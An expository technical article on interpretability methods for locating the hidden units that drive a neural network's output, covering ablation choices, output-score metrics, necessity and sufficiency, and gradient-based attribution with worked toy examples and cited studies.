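# Finding the hidden units that drive a neural network's output: stepwise sensitivity analysis and ablation

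## What it means for a hidden unit to drive an output

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple computing elements called units. The hidden units are the ones between the input and the output. A trained network may have thousands or millions of them, but only some matter for any one prediction. Researchers look for those units to understand how the network produces its output, or to remove the rest. They can change a unit's value slightly and measure how the output changes (sensitivity analysis), or remove the unit and run the network again (ablation).

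### Units, layers and the output score

*Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the standard definition of a unit. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result on a given input is the unit's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. In many papers, units are called "neurons". Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace that name to a simplified model of the biological neuron from 1943, and add that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology. In image networks, the unit of interest is often a channel, which is a grid of activations computed with the same set of weights.

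Units are arranged in layers. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the whole network is a composition of functions, as the lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2026) put it. Computing the layers in order, from input to output, is called a forward pass. The last layer usually produces many numbers, one for each class or each possible next word. Measuring a unit's effect on the output requires choosing one of these numbers, called the output score. It is often the logit of the predicted class, which is the class's raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities.

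The size of a unit's weights is an unreliable guide to its importance. In *Skeletonization*, a paper from the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky explain why a unit with large outgoing weights may still have little influence: its effects may cancel further on, the units it feeds may be near saturation or have weak connections of their own, or its activation may hardly vary, in which case a bias could replace it. They trained a small network on four inputs whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input alone was enough for perfect performance, and removing inputs and measuring the error showed that only the first one mattered. The learned weights nevertheless followed the correlations (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, averaged over 100 runs).

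### A network small enough to work by hand

Take four first-layer units, h1 to h4, which feed four units in a second layer:

p = ReLU(h1 + h2)

q = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

r = h3

t = h4

The output score is

y = 4p − 4q + r − 2t

and the network predicts the class when y is above 0. How the raw input produces the first-layer activations makes no difference to the arithmetic, so an input here is just four values of h. Input A has h = (1, 1, 1, 0.5) and input B has h = (2, 0, 1, 0.5).

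On input A, h1 + h2 = 2, so p = 2, q = 1, r = 1 and t = 0.5. The output is therefore y = 8 − 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. Input B has the same sum, so its second-layer values are the same and y is again 4.

Most of the score comes from p and q, which depend only on that sum. While the sum is between 0 and 1, q is 0 and y rises four times as fast as the sum. Above 1, q grows as fast as p, so 4p − 4q stays at 4 however large the sum becomes. This is the simplest form of the cancellation Mozer and Smolensky describe.

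### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

Saying that h1 drives the output on input A could mean that a small change in h1 changes y. This is sensitivity, measured by the derivative of y with respect to h1. The path through p contributes 4 to this derivative and the path through q contributes −4, so the derivative is 0. Raising h1 from 1 to 1.1 leaves y at 4. A gradient score, which multiplies the activation by this derivative, is therefore 0 for h1. The derivative is 1 for h3 and −2 for h4.

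It could also mean that h1 is necessary, so that removing it changes the prediction. Ablation tests this by replacing the unit's activation with a fixed or borrowed value, here zero, and running the network again. With h1 = 0, the sum drops to 1, p is 1, q is 0, and y is still 4. Removing h2 alone gives the same result. Removing both units sets p and q to 0, which leaves y = 1 − 1 = 0, and the network no longer predicts the class. So h1 and h2 form a necessary set (units whose joint removal changes the prediction), though neither is necessary by itself. This is redundancy, where several units carry the same contribution.

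It could also mean that h1 is sufficient to produce the output without the others. A set of units is sufficient if it preserves the prediction when the other units under test are ablated. On input A, keeping h1 and setting h2, h3 and h4 to zero gives a y of 4, so h1 alone is a sufficient set for that input.

| What happens to input A | p | q | r | t | y | Network predicts the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
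| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | yes |
| h1 rises to 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | yes |
| h1 goes to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | yes |
| h1 and h2 go to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| h2, h3 and h4 go to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | yes |

Someone who measured only derivatives, or removed units only one at a time, would discard h1 and h2 as irrelevant, even though they are the two units the prediction depends on.

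The answers also depend on the input. On input B, the derivative for h1 is again 0, but h2 is inactive and no other unit compensates for the loss of h1, so removing h1 alone brings y to 0. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) lists inferring a general causal role from local sensitivity as one of the common gaps between evidence and claims in this field.

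Whether a set of units is sufficient or necessary also depends on what counts as preserving or destroying the output. If only h3 is kept on input A, y is 1. The predicted class doesn't change, so h3 is also a sufficient set, even though the score has fallen by three quarters. If h3 is removed along with h1 and h2, y falls to −1, so the three units form a necessary set with one superfluous member. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence in three language models. Whether a group of neurons looks like the only one that produces an effect depends on the threshold (half the effect, or a changed answer) and on the margin, which is the predicted answer's lead over its strongest rival. The paper warns in particular about statements such as "removing these 18 neurons changes the answer", because such a result proves that one intervention works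 but doesn't describe the mechanism the model needs.

### The same tests in large models

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of ablation on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far ablation moved the model's probabilities for the next word (zero means no change). On randomly sampled prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. To test sufficiency, they kept the six neurons, plus four that rank as important on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons of the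 same kind in those six layers, which gave a median divergence of 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues also removed everything in the six layers except the four general-purpose neurons, and got a median of 3.15. The sufficiency result depends on this comparison, because if the six layers contributed nothing to the prediction, any group of neurons in them would count as sufficient. The other layers and the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, ran as usual, so the six neurons are sufficient only within their layers and could not produce the word on their own.

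*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) limits its claim in a similar way. It studies neurons that matter for arithmetic whether the problem is written in symbols, code or words, using a "keep-only" experiment to test whether they are sufficient and a "knockout" experiment to test whether they are necessary. The neurons are both sufficient and necessary within the late layers, with attention and the earlier layers left intact.

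Some researchers use "sufficient" for a different experiment. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models make verbs agree with their subjects, calls a component sufficient if altering its activations has roughly the same effect as swapping the subject for its singular or plural counterpart. Nothing else has to be ablated. The paper reserves "faithful" for circuits that preserve performance when everything outside them is ablated, and does not use that test because the outside of a single component is hard to define. Results for one meaning of "sufficient" do not carry over to the other, because a component that can change the output when its activations are altered may be unable to produce that output by itself.

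A network may not need a component even if changing that component changes the output. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) gives an example. The study fitted a simple classifier to the 9,216 neurons of BERT, an older language model, to tell human writing from machine writing. Copying activations from a donor text into a selected set of neurons flipped "human" verdicts at 10 to 16 times the rate for random neurons. Yet when the study replaced the same set, between 53 and 92 neurons, with their average values, accuracy fell by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, about as much as when it replaced random neurons. Thousands of other neurons carried overlapping information, and the classifier could read those instead. The study treats this result as a lower bound, because average values can put a network into states it never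 reaches in normal use, and a further test with copied activations did find partial necessity. Joshi and colleagues state the general rule that an intervention that shifts the output shows that the component can be used to control the behaviour, but other pathways may serve equally well.

### Where the methods come from

To decide which units to trim from a network, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error on the training set without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they multiplied each unit's output by a factor α, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is removed. Relevance is then the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1, and they estimated it as −∂E/∂α, where E is the error and the derivative is taken at α = 1. This derivative comes from a calculation much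 like the one that trains the network, but the estimate holds only if the slope at 1 stays the same down to 0. The scores also depended on the choice of error. In one test, a hidden unit that handled fifteen cases scored 1.49 and one that handled a single exception scored 0.17, which is a sensible order, but using squared error reversed it. To trim a network, they trained it, scored its units, removed the unit with the smallest score, and repeated the process. They were surprised that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required level even before retraining, though these were toy problems with a handful of hidden units.

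Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the idea to individual weights soon afterwards. The first derivatives of the error vanish at the end of training, so they estimated the increase in error from deleting a weight u as hu²/2, where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to u. They also assumed that deleting several weights increases the error by the sum of the individual increases. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the predictions matched the measured error for about 800 deletions, some 30 per cent, and then diverged from it, partly because the neglected interactions grew. (On input A, removing h1 or h2 alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 4.) Meanwhile, psychologists were damaging networks to imitate brain injury. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, found that lesions to virtually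 any part of a model of reading produced the error pattern of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. The errors alone did not reveal where the damage lay, which is a problem for locating a function by its lesion. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, compared methods of damaging networks, including cutting connections, adding noise and removing units, and found that the choice of method can change the resulting deficit.

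### Two senses of "stepwise"

"Stepwise" refers to two procedures. One is a layer-by-layer search, in which each step moves back one layer. It starts at the output, picks the units that matter in the last hidden layer, then picks the units that feed those, and so on. In the small network, it would begin with p, q, r and t and then turn to h1 to h4.

In a sequential search, the researcher removes or restores one unit at a time, measures again after each step, and uses the new measurement to choose the next unit. Measuring again matters on input A because removing h2 has no effect while h1 is present but lowers the output by 4 once h1 is gone.

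Mozer and Smolensky's loop is an early sequential search, but they retrained the network after each cut, so the remaining units can compensate for the one removed. The units left at the end are therefore enough for a network that has adapted to having only them. Finding which units drive the original network's output requires keeping the weights fixed throughout.

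## Choosing what to measure and what to put in a removed unit's place

Before searching, the researcher has to choose a metric for the damage, a value to replace a removed unit's activation, and the units, text positions and inputs to test. These choices can reverse the ranking of two units, as they do below for h1 and h3 in the small network.

### The output score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

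The logit of the predicted token is the easiest score to divide among units. Most current language models are transformers, in which each unit multiplies its activation by fixed weights and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The logits are computed from the final total. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) writes a logit as an exact sum of one term per unit, plus a contribution directly from the input.

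The same logit is a poor measure of damage. Just before computing the logits, a transformer normalizes the residual stream by dividing it by its own size. Removing units takes terms out of the stream and usually makes it smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every logit grows in magnitude. A change in the predicted token's logit then combines the removal's effect on that token with a change that affects the whole vocabulary.

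Suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary gives the predicted token a logit of 10 and the other token 8. Removing a unit subtracts 1 from the predicted token's logit and shrinks the residual stream by a fifth, so normalization multiplies both logits by 1.25. The table compares five scores before and after the removal, and its middle column shows the effect of the rescaling alone.

| Score | Before | Rescaling only | Removal and rescaling |
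|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the predicted token | 10 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| Margin | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Log probability | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The removal raised the predicted token's raw logit, which makes it look helpful, but it hurt the prediction because it reduced the margin (the token's lead over its strongest rival). Oskin prefers the margin because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. Normalization multiplies the logits, though, so it also scales the margin, from 2 to 2.5 in the middle column. A small rise or fall in the margin may therefore come from normalization. But multiplying by a positive number can't change the margin's sign, so if the margin reaches zero, the prediction has changed, whatever happened to the size of the residual stream.

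How much the choice of measure matters depends on the model. Oskin removed growing numbers of units from several models and counted how often the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of the effect. On the released GPT-2, an early language model, they disagreed in 39 per cent of cases at the median number of removals and in 45 per cent at the worst. The figures were 30 and 40 per cent for OLMo-2 1B, but only 5 and 17 per cent for Qwen2.5 1.5B. On GPT-2 and OLMo-2, the damage measured by the raw logit also fell at some steps as more units were removed, which never happened with the margin.

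Probability is easier to interpret than the margin, but it hardly moves when the model is nearly certain. In a two-way choice, a fall in the margin from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by less than 0.02, while a fall from 4 to 2 lowers it by 0.10. Log probability is equally flat near certainty, but once another output overtakes the original prediction, it keeps falling roughly in step with the margin, while probability levels off near zero. Log probability also takes every competing output into account, while the margin uses only the strongest, so it is the natural score for measuring how likely a given text is under the model.

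KL divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), compares the whole distribution p before the ablation with the distribution q after it, so it doesn't require choosing a rival. Its values are harder to interpret. Shilov and colleagues count a group of neurons as necessary if removing it produces a divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if keeping it holds the divergence to 0.2 or less. They also report the change in the top token's probability. Removing their six "an" neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average, from a starting mean of 0.57.

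KL divergence also doesn't show whether removing a unit raised or lowered the predicted word's probability. In one of their examples, zeroing two neurons leaves "fractions" as the prediction but raises its probability from 0.21 to 0.74. The rise shows that the neurons had been suppressing the word, whereas KL divergence only measures how much the output distribution changed.

Many studies compare the predicted token with one fixed alternative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. After "The parents", their score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This isolates grammatical number, but a third word could overtake both without changing the score. Following Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that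 locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. They add that no choice is perfect, because the score helps to define the task.

Some units lower the output, and the researcher has to decide whether to look for them. On input A, zeroing h4 raises y from 4 to 5. A researcher looking for units that support the prediction would leave h4 out, while one who wants to account for everything the network does would include it. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier studies mixed these aims, so their benchmark has two measures. One rewards a set of components for performing well, even better than the full model, and the other penalizes any difference from the full model's performance.

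### What to write in the unit's place

A removed unit still needs a value, because later layers take a number from it as input, and nothing in a transformer's design marks one number as "absent". There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation writes 0.
- Mean ablation writes the unit's average activation over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the activation the unit has on another input, drawn at random.
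- Optimal ablation writes the constant that changes the network's output least, on average over a set of inputs.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define that constant as

a* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, M_A(x, a) is its output with unit A set to a, L measures the distance between the two, and E is the average over the inputs. No closed formula gives a*, so the search for it starts at the mean and proceeds by gradient descent, the method that trains networks.

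On input A, where h = (1, 1, 1, 0.5) and y = 4, zeroing h1 and h2 brings y to 0. If every unit has a mean of 0.5, setting h1 and h2 to their means makes their sum 1, so p = 1, q = 0 and y = 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. The pair is therefore necessary under zero ablation, but replacing it with its means has no effect.

An input C with h = (0, 0, 0, 0.5) shows what the means hide. Its output is −1, so the network does not predict the class. The mean of every unit over A and C is 0.5. The next table shows the results of replacing h1 and h2 on both inputs. Its last column gives L, the mean squared change in y.

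| Written into h1 and h2 | y on A (was 4) | y on C (was −1) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 8 |
| The means, 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Both values from A or both from C, at random | 4 or 0 | 3 or −1 | 8 |
| The optimal constants, for example 0.25 and 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Setting h1 and h2 to zero damages the output on A but does not change it on C, where both units are already 0. Replacing them with their means leaves the output on A intact but damages it on C, where the network now predicts the class. Mean ablation therefore detects that the pair matters, but only on an input that differs from the average in a way that affects the output.

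Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes the information the unit carried about the input, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Writing the means into C is spoofing, because the network then responds much as it would to A. Only the harm from deletion reflects the unit's importance. Every replacement chosen without regard to the input deletes the same information, so Li and Janson argue that the one with the lowest loss spoofs the least. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of these because the loss from writing random values is an average of the losses from writing constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

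They tested the idea on GPT-2 small with sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the receiver's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent of that under resampling and 33 per cent of that under mean ablation. They take this to mean that most of the damage measured by the usual methods is spoofing.

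Optimal ablation has the lowest loss by definition, so those percentages alone don't show that it ranks components better. A more informative test compares its ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a sentence that differs only in the detail under study, here the names. Optimal ablation's ranking agreed best with the counterfactual one, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both means and resampling and 0.59 for zeros. The components were whole attention heads and blocks of units, whose outputs contain many numbers to optimize. A single unit's output is only one number, so the gap between the methods may be smaller for single units.

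Optimal ablation is useless on a single input, because the best constant would be the unit's own activation and the loss would be zero for every unit. It also takes a lot of compute, and Mueller and colleagues found the exact version impractical on larger models. Zero ablation needs no data and removes a unit's whole contribution. Mean ablation keeps the unit's average contribution and removes only its variation, which may be what the researcher wants if the average merely acts as a bias.

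### Unfamiliar states

The standard objection to ablation is that it puts a network into states that don't occur in normal use. Li and Janson describe the worst case as a conflict between the inserted value and the information about the input that the other units still carry. Later activations may then take values that never came up in training, for which the network has learned no sensible response. The score could drop for this reason even if the unit itself matters very little.

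This objection applies to both zero and the mean. A ReLU unit is often at 0 anyway, but many newer models use units whose activations can take either sign. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B, Oskin found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction were negative, so zero is in the middle of their range and doesn't mean "off". The mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, h1 is either 1 or 0 over inputs A and C, so it never takes its mean value of 0.5.

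As its defenders point out, resampling uses only values that the unit really takes. This answers the objection for each unit separately, but the combination of values may still be new. If h1 comes from A and h2 from C, the pair is (1, 0), which neither input produces. Using this pair on A leaves y at 4 and hides the pair's importance, because either unit's original value is enough to keep the score up.

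Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict by using a donor input that is almost identical to the original. Someone has to construct these inputs by hand for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable pairs. Li and Janson point out that a donor resembling the original can also preserve information the ablation was supposed to remove. The choice of donor also changes the task being measured. Mueller and colleagues note that if the donor replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to the random one, which is easier than producing the right name from among all words.

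*MIB* also compares counterfactual, mean and optimal replacement values, using each with a gradient-based method that scores the connections between components. Mueller and colleagues simplified optimal ablation by fitting the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the choice of connections. For GPT-2 on the names task, the resulting circuits differed from the full model's behaviour by 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, where 0 is best.

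But the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the answers without ablating anything. On that model the order reversed, with means scoring 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73, where 1 is perfect. A result from one small model isn't conclusive, but much of the large advantage of counterfactual values on GPT-2 probably comes from the way the benchmark tests circuits.

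### Why sufficiency depends more on the replacement

Oskin compared three replacement values on the same sets of units, those contributing most to a prediction. Replacing these units changed the prediction in 81 per cent of cases with zeros, 74 per cent with means and 75 per cent with resampled values. Keeping them and replacing all the others preserved the prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values.

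A necessity test replaces a few units that make large contributions, and those contributions disappear whatever the replacement values are. A sufficiency test replaces tens of thousands of units, so the replacement values make up most of the network's state. Using zeros can make the set being tested look more sufficient than it is. In the model Oskin tested, the contributions against the predicted token added up to about twenty times the net contribution towards it. Zeroing everything outside the set also removes those opposing contributions, which can raise the predicted token's logit above its value in the intact model.

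In the small network, the choice can decide which unit looks sufficient. Studies often put the score on a scale called faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the score with only the set C kept, m(∅) the score with everything replaced, and m(N) the score of the intact network. A value of 0 means that keeping the set achieves nothing, and 1 means that it recovers the full score. On input A:

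| Units kept | y, others at zero | Faithfulness | y, others at their means | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| h1 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| h3 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

When removed units are set to zero, h1 accounts for the whole score and h3 for a quarter of it. When they are set to their means, the values for h1 and h2 already add up to 1, so y is 3.5 before any unit is kept, and only the amount by which h3 exceeds its mean remains to be explained. Both results are correct, but zeros show which units can build the score from nothing, while means show which units set this input apart from an average one. With means, the network predicts the class even when no units are kept, so every set in the table would pass a test that only checks whether the prediction stays the same.

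Oskin also tried a replacement that keeps the network closer to its normal state. For each layer, a fixed linear map predicts the layer's output from its input, and this prediction takes the place of the removed units. Replacing one whole layer this way left the predicted token unchanged in a median of 92 per cent of cases. Excluding predictions that the replacement produced on its own, a search for sufficient sets found a median of 18 components, against 16 with zeros. Small sufficient sets are therefore not just a result of setting the removed units to zero. The two searches may still have found different units, and judging by the 33, 5 and 3 per cent above, a set found with one replacement may not work with another.

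### Neurons or learned features

Researchers have often avoided single neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so a feature may be spread over many neurons. Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They can ablate these features just as they ablate neurons.

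The usual argument for features is that a behaviour needs fewer of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four types of sentence that involve subject-verb agreement. For each type, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their means, and measured the result on 40 new pairs.

Much of the apparent advantage of features over neurons came from which values earlier studies had counted as neurons. A block of units first applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, then mixes the activations into an output vector. Earlier studies had used the entries of that vector. Each entry is a weighted sum over thousands of units, and the network applies no function to it individually, so there is little reason for a single entry to have a distinct role. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before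 the mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than feature circuits. A better scoring method closed the gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results.

Neurons also require no second network, and they reproduce the model exactly, whereas an autoencoder leaves an error that its features do not explain. Some neurons have a recognizable role. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found that scaling one neuron's activation changed the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

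In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues looked for the parts of a hidden vector that carry a given piece of information, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, and tested these parts by swapping them between questions. On easy science questions, swapping the vector's own entries gave the expected result 82 per cent of the time in Gemma 2 and 85 per cent in Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, compared with 70 and 74 per cent for autoencoder features. A method that used the right answers to learn its own directions did best, at 88 per cent in both models, so single entries are not always the best description. Mueller and colleagues count any entry of a hidden vector as a "neuron", which is a broader class than the units Arora and colleagues recommend.

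Subject-verb agreement is also a simple behaviour. When Shilov and colleagues searched ordinary text for groups of at most 128 neurons, they could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. Their search may have missed groups, but some computations probably do not reduce to a few neurons. The case for starting with neurons is that they take no extra work to obtain and that features have yet to show a clear advantage. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

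The size of the unit also affects the count. In the model Oskin trained, each attention head, one of several parallel parts of the attention mechanism, has 64 channels. Counting each channel separately gave 53 components that carried 90 per cent of a typical prediction, 27 per cent of them in attention. Counting whole heads instead gave 24 components, 45 per cent of them in attention. Totals from studies that count units of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

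### Positions and inputs

A language model computes every unit at each token, so one unit has twenty activations on a text of twenty tokens. Arora and colleagues treat these as twenty separate candidates, because a unit may matter only at the subject of a sentence. Shilov and colleagues and Oskin alter units only at the position where the model is about to predict. Attention can still bring in information from earlier tokens, where the units are unaltered, so a set of units that passes such a test is sufficient only at that position. Ablating a unit at all positions also removes its contribution at earlier tokens, but disturbs far more of the computation.

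A search can also cover one input or many. In the small network, zeroing h1 has no effect for input A and an effect of 4 for input B, so the average effect of 2 matches neither. Averaging over many examples of a task, as Arora and colleagues do, favours units that matter regularly in the task and can miss a unit that is decisive in a few cases. Such units are common. In the models Oskin examined, 79 to 100 per cent of the distinct components in a model's sufficient sets appeared in the set for only one prediction. Shilov and colleagues combine the two approaches by looking for groups that recur across millions of prompts and then testing each group on one prompt at a time.

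The inputs should be ones the model handles well. GPT-2 small gets 92 per cent of the names task right but only 6 per cent of *MIB*'s simplest multiple-choice questions, so it has hardly any multiple-choice ability to trace. Oskin found that confident predictions depend on fewer components, and included only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3. A different cutoff would select a different group of predictions, so anyone repeating the measurement needs to know the cutoff as well as the score and the replacement value.

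## Scoring every unit once: single ablations and gradients

Once an output score and a replacement value are chosen, the simplest search scores each unit once and ranks them. One way to score the units is to remove each in turn, restoring it before removing the next, and measure how much the output score changes. This is exact, but the network has to run again for every unit. The other way is to compute the slope of the output score with respect to every activation and use the slopes to estimate the effect of each removal. A single backward pass, the calculation that supplies derivatives during training, gives all the slopes.

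### Removing each unit in turn

The single-ablation score of a unit is the fall in the output score when that unit alone goes to zero:

Δᵢ = y(h) − y(h with hᵢ = 0)

On input A, where h = (1, 1, 1, 0.5) and y = 4, the scores of h1 to h4 are 0, 0, 1 and −1. On input B, where h = (2, 0, 1, 0.5) and y is also 4, they are 4, 0, 1 and −1. A negative score means the unit was lowering the output.

Scoring a unit over a whole dataset means combining the results from many inputs. In *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) replaced each hidden unit's activation with its mean over the training data and took the root-mean-square change in each of the network's outputs. Squaring keeps rises on some inputs from cancelling falls on others, but it also discards the sign. With zero as the replacement value, h3 and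 h4 would both score 1, although h3 raises the output and h4 lowers it. Watanabe and colleagues wanted unsigned scores because they then grouped the units with a method that accepts no negative values, but a researcher looking for the units behind a prediction usually needs the sign.

### What the gradient score estimates

Let F(a) be the output score as a function of one unit's activation a. The other units in its layer keep their values, and the later layers are free to change. Taylor's theorem gives the score with the unit at zero as

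F(0) = F(a) − a F′(a) + (a²/2) F″(c)

for some c between 0 and a. Rearranging gives the cost of the ablation:

F(a) − F(0) = a F′(a) − (a²/2) F″(c)

The left side is the single-ablation score, and the first term on the right, activation times derivative, is the gradient score. The last term is the error, which depends on the curvature F″, the rate at which the slope changes between 0 and a. If F is a straight line, the two scores are equal. For a given curvature, the error grows with the square of the activation, so the gradient score is least reliable for strongly active units. Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of relevance has the same form, with the training error in place of the output score.

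In a ReLU network, F consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. The curvature is zero on the pieces and undefined at the kinks, so the error comes entirely from the kinks between 0 and a. If the slope changes by J at activation v, that kink adds −vJ to the true drop in F from ablation, and the sum over those kinks replaces the last term of the formula.

On input B, y stops rising once h1 reaches 1. The slope at h1 = 2 is 0, so the gradient score is 2 × 0 = 0, but removing h1 lowers y by 4. The formula accounts for the difference because the slope drops by 4 at the kink at h1 = 1, which adds 1 × 4. In this problem, called saturation, the output depends on the unit but no longer responds to small changes in it.

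The gradient score can also be too high. Suppose the output score is q instead of y. On input B, q is 1 and its slope with respect to h1 is 1, so h1 has a gradient score of 2. Removing h1 lowers q by only 1, because the first half of h1's rise had no effect on q.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact formula for the drop in output when one input feature is removed. The drop equals the feature's value times the average slope as that feature alone goes from zero to its value. The formula also holds for a hidden unit. On input B, the slope for h1 is 4 over the first half of its range and 0 over the second, so the average is 2. Multiplying this by h1's value of 2 gives the correct drop of 4. The gradient score replaces the average slope with the slope at the end of the range.

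### Averaging the slope along a path

Averaging the slope for one unit at a time takes at least as much work as ablating it. Integrated gradients, a method first developed for scoring input features, raises all the activations together and averages the slopes along the way. If every activation starts at zero and rises in proportion to its final value, the score of unit i is

hᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hᵢ(αh) dα

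where α is the fraction of the way travelled. On both inputs, h1 + h2 equals 2α. The slope for h1 and h2 is therefore 4 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, which averages 2. The table compares this path score with the other two.

| Unit | A: ablation | A: gradient | A: path | B: ablation | B: gradient | B: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
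| h3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Setting all four units to zero lowers y from 4 to 0 on either input, and the path scores sum to that change. This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, y changes at a rate equal to the sum of hᵢ ∂y/∂hᵢ over the units, so integrating this rate along the path gives the total change in y. The single-ablation scores lack this property. On input A they sum to 0, because h1 and h2 can each compensate for the loss of the other. The path score of 2 for h1 on A is a share of what the units produce together, and does not predict how much removing h1 alone would lower y.

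Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, applied integrated gradients to hidden units by moving the network's input. They start from a baseline input, such as a black image, and change it in a straight line into the real one, while the hidden activations follow whatever course the earlier layers give them. They call the resulting score conductance. They defined it as a sum over all the input variables, which was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to remove that sum:

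conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a)(da/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ (slope at step k) × (aₖ − aₖ₋₁)

The approximation on the right divides the path into steps, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in the unit's activation, and adds up the products. With too few steps, the result is inaccurate. On the straight path to input B, five steps give h1 a score of 3.2 instead of 4. Completeness makes the error easy to notice, because the four scores then also sum to 3.2.

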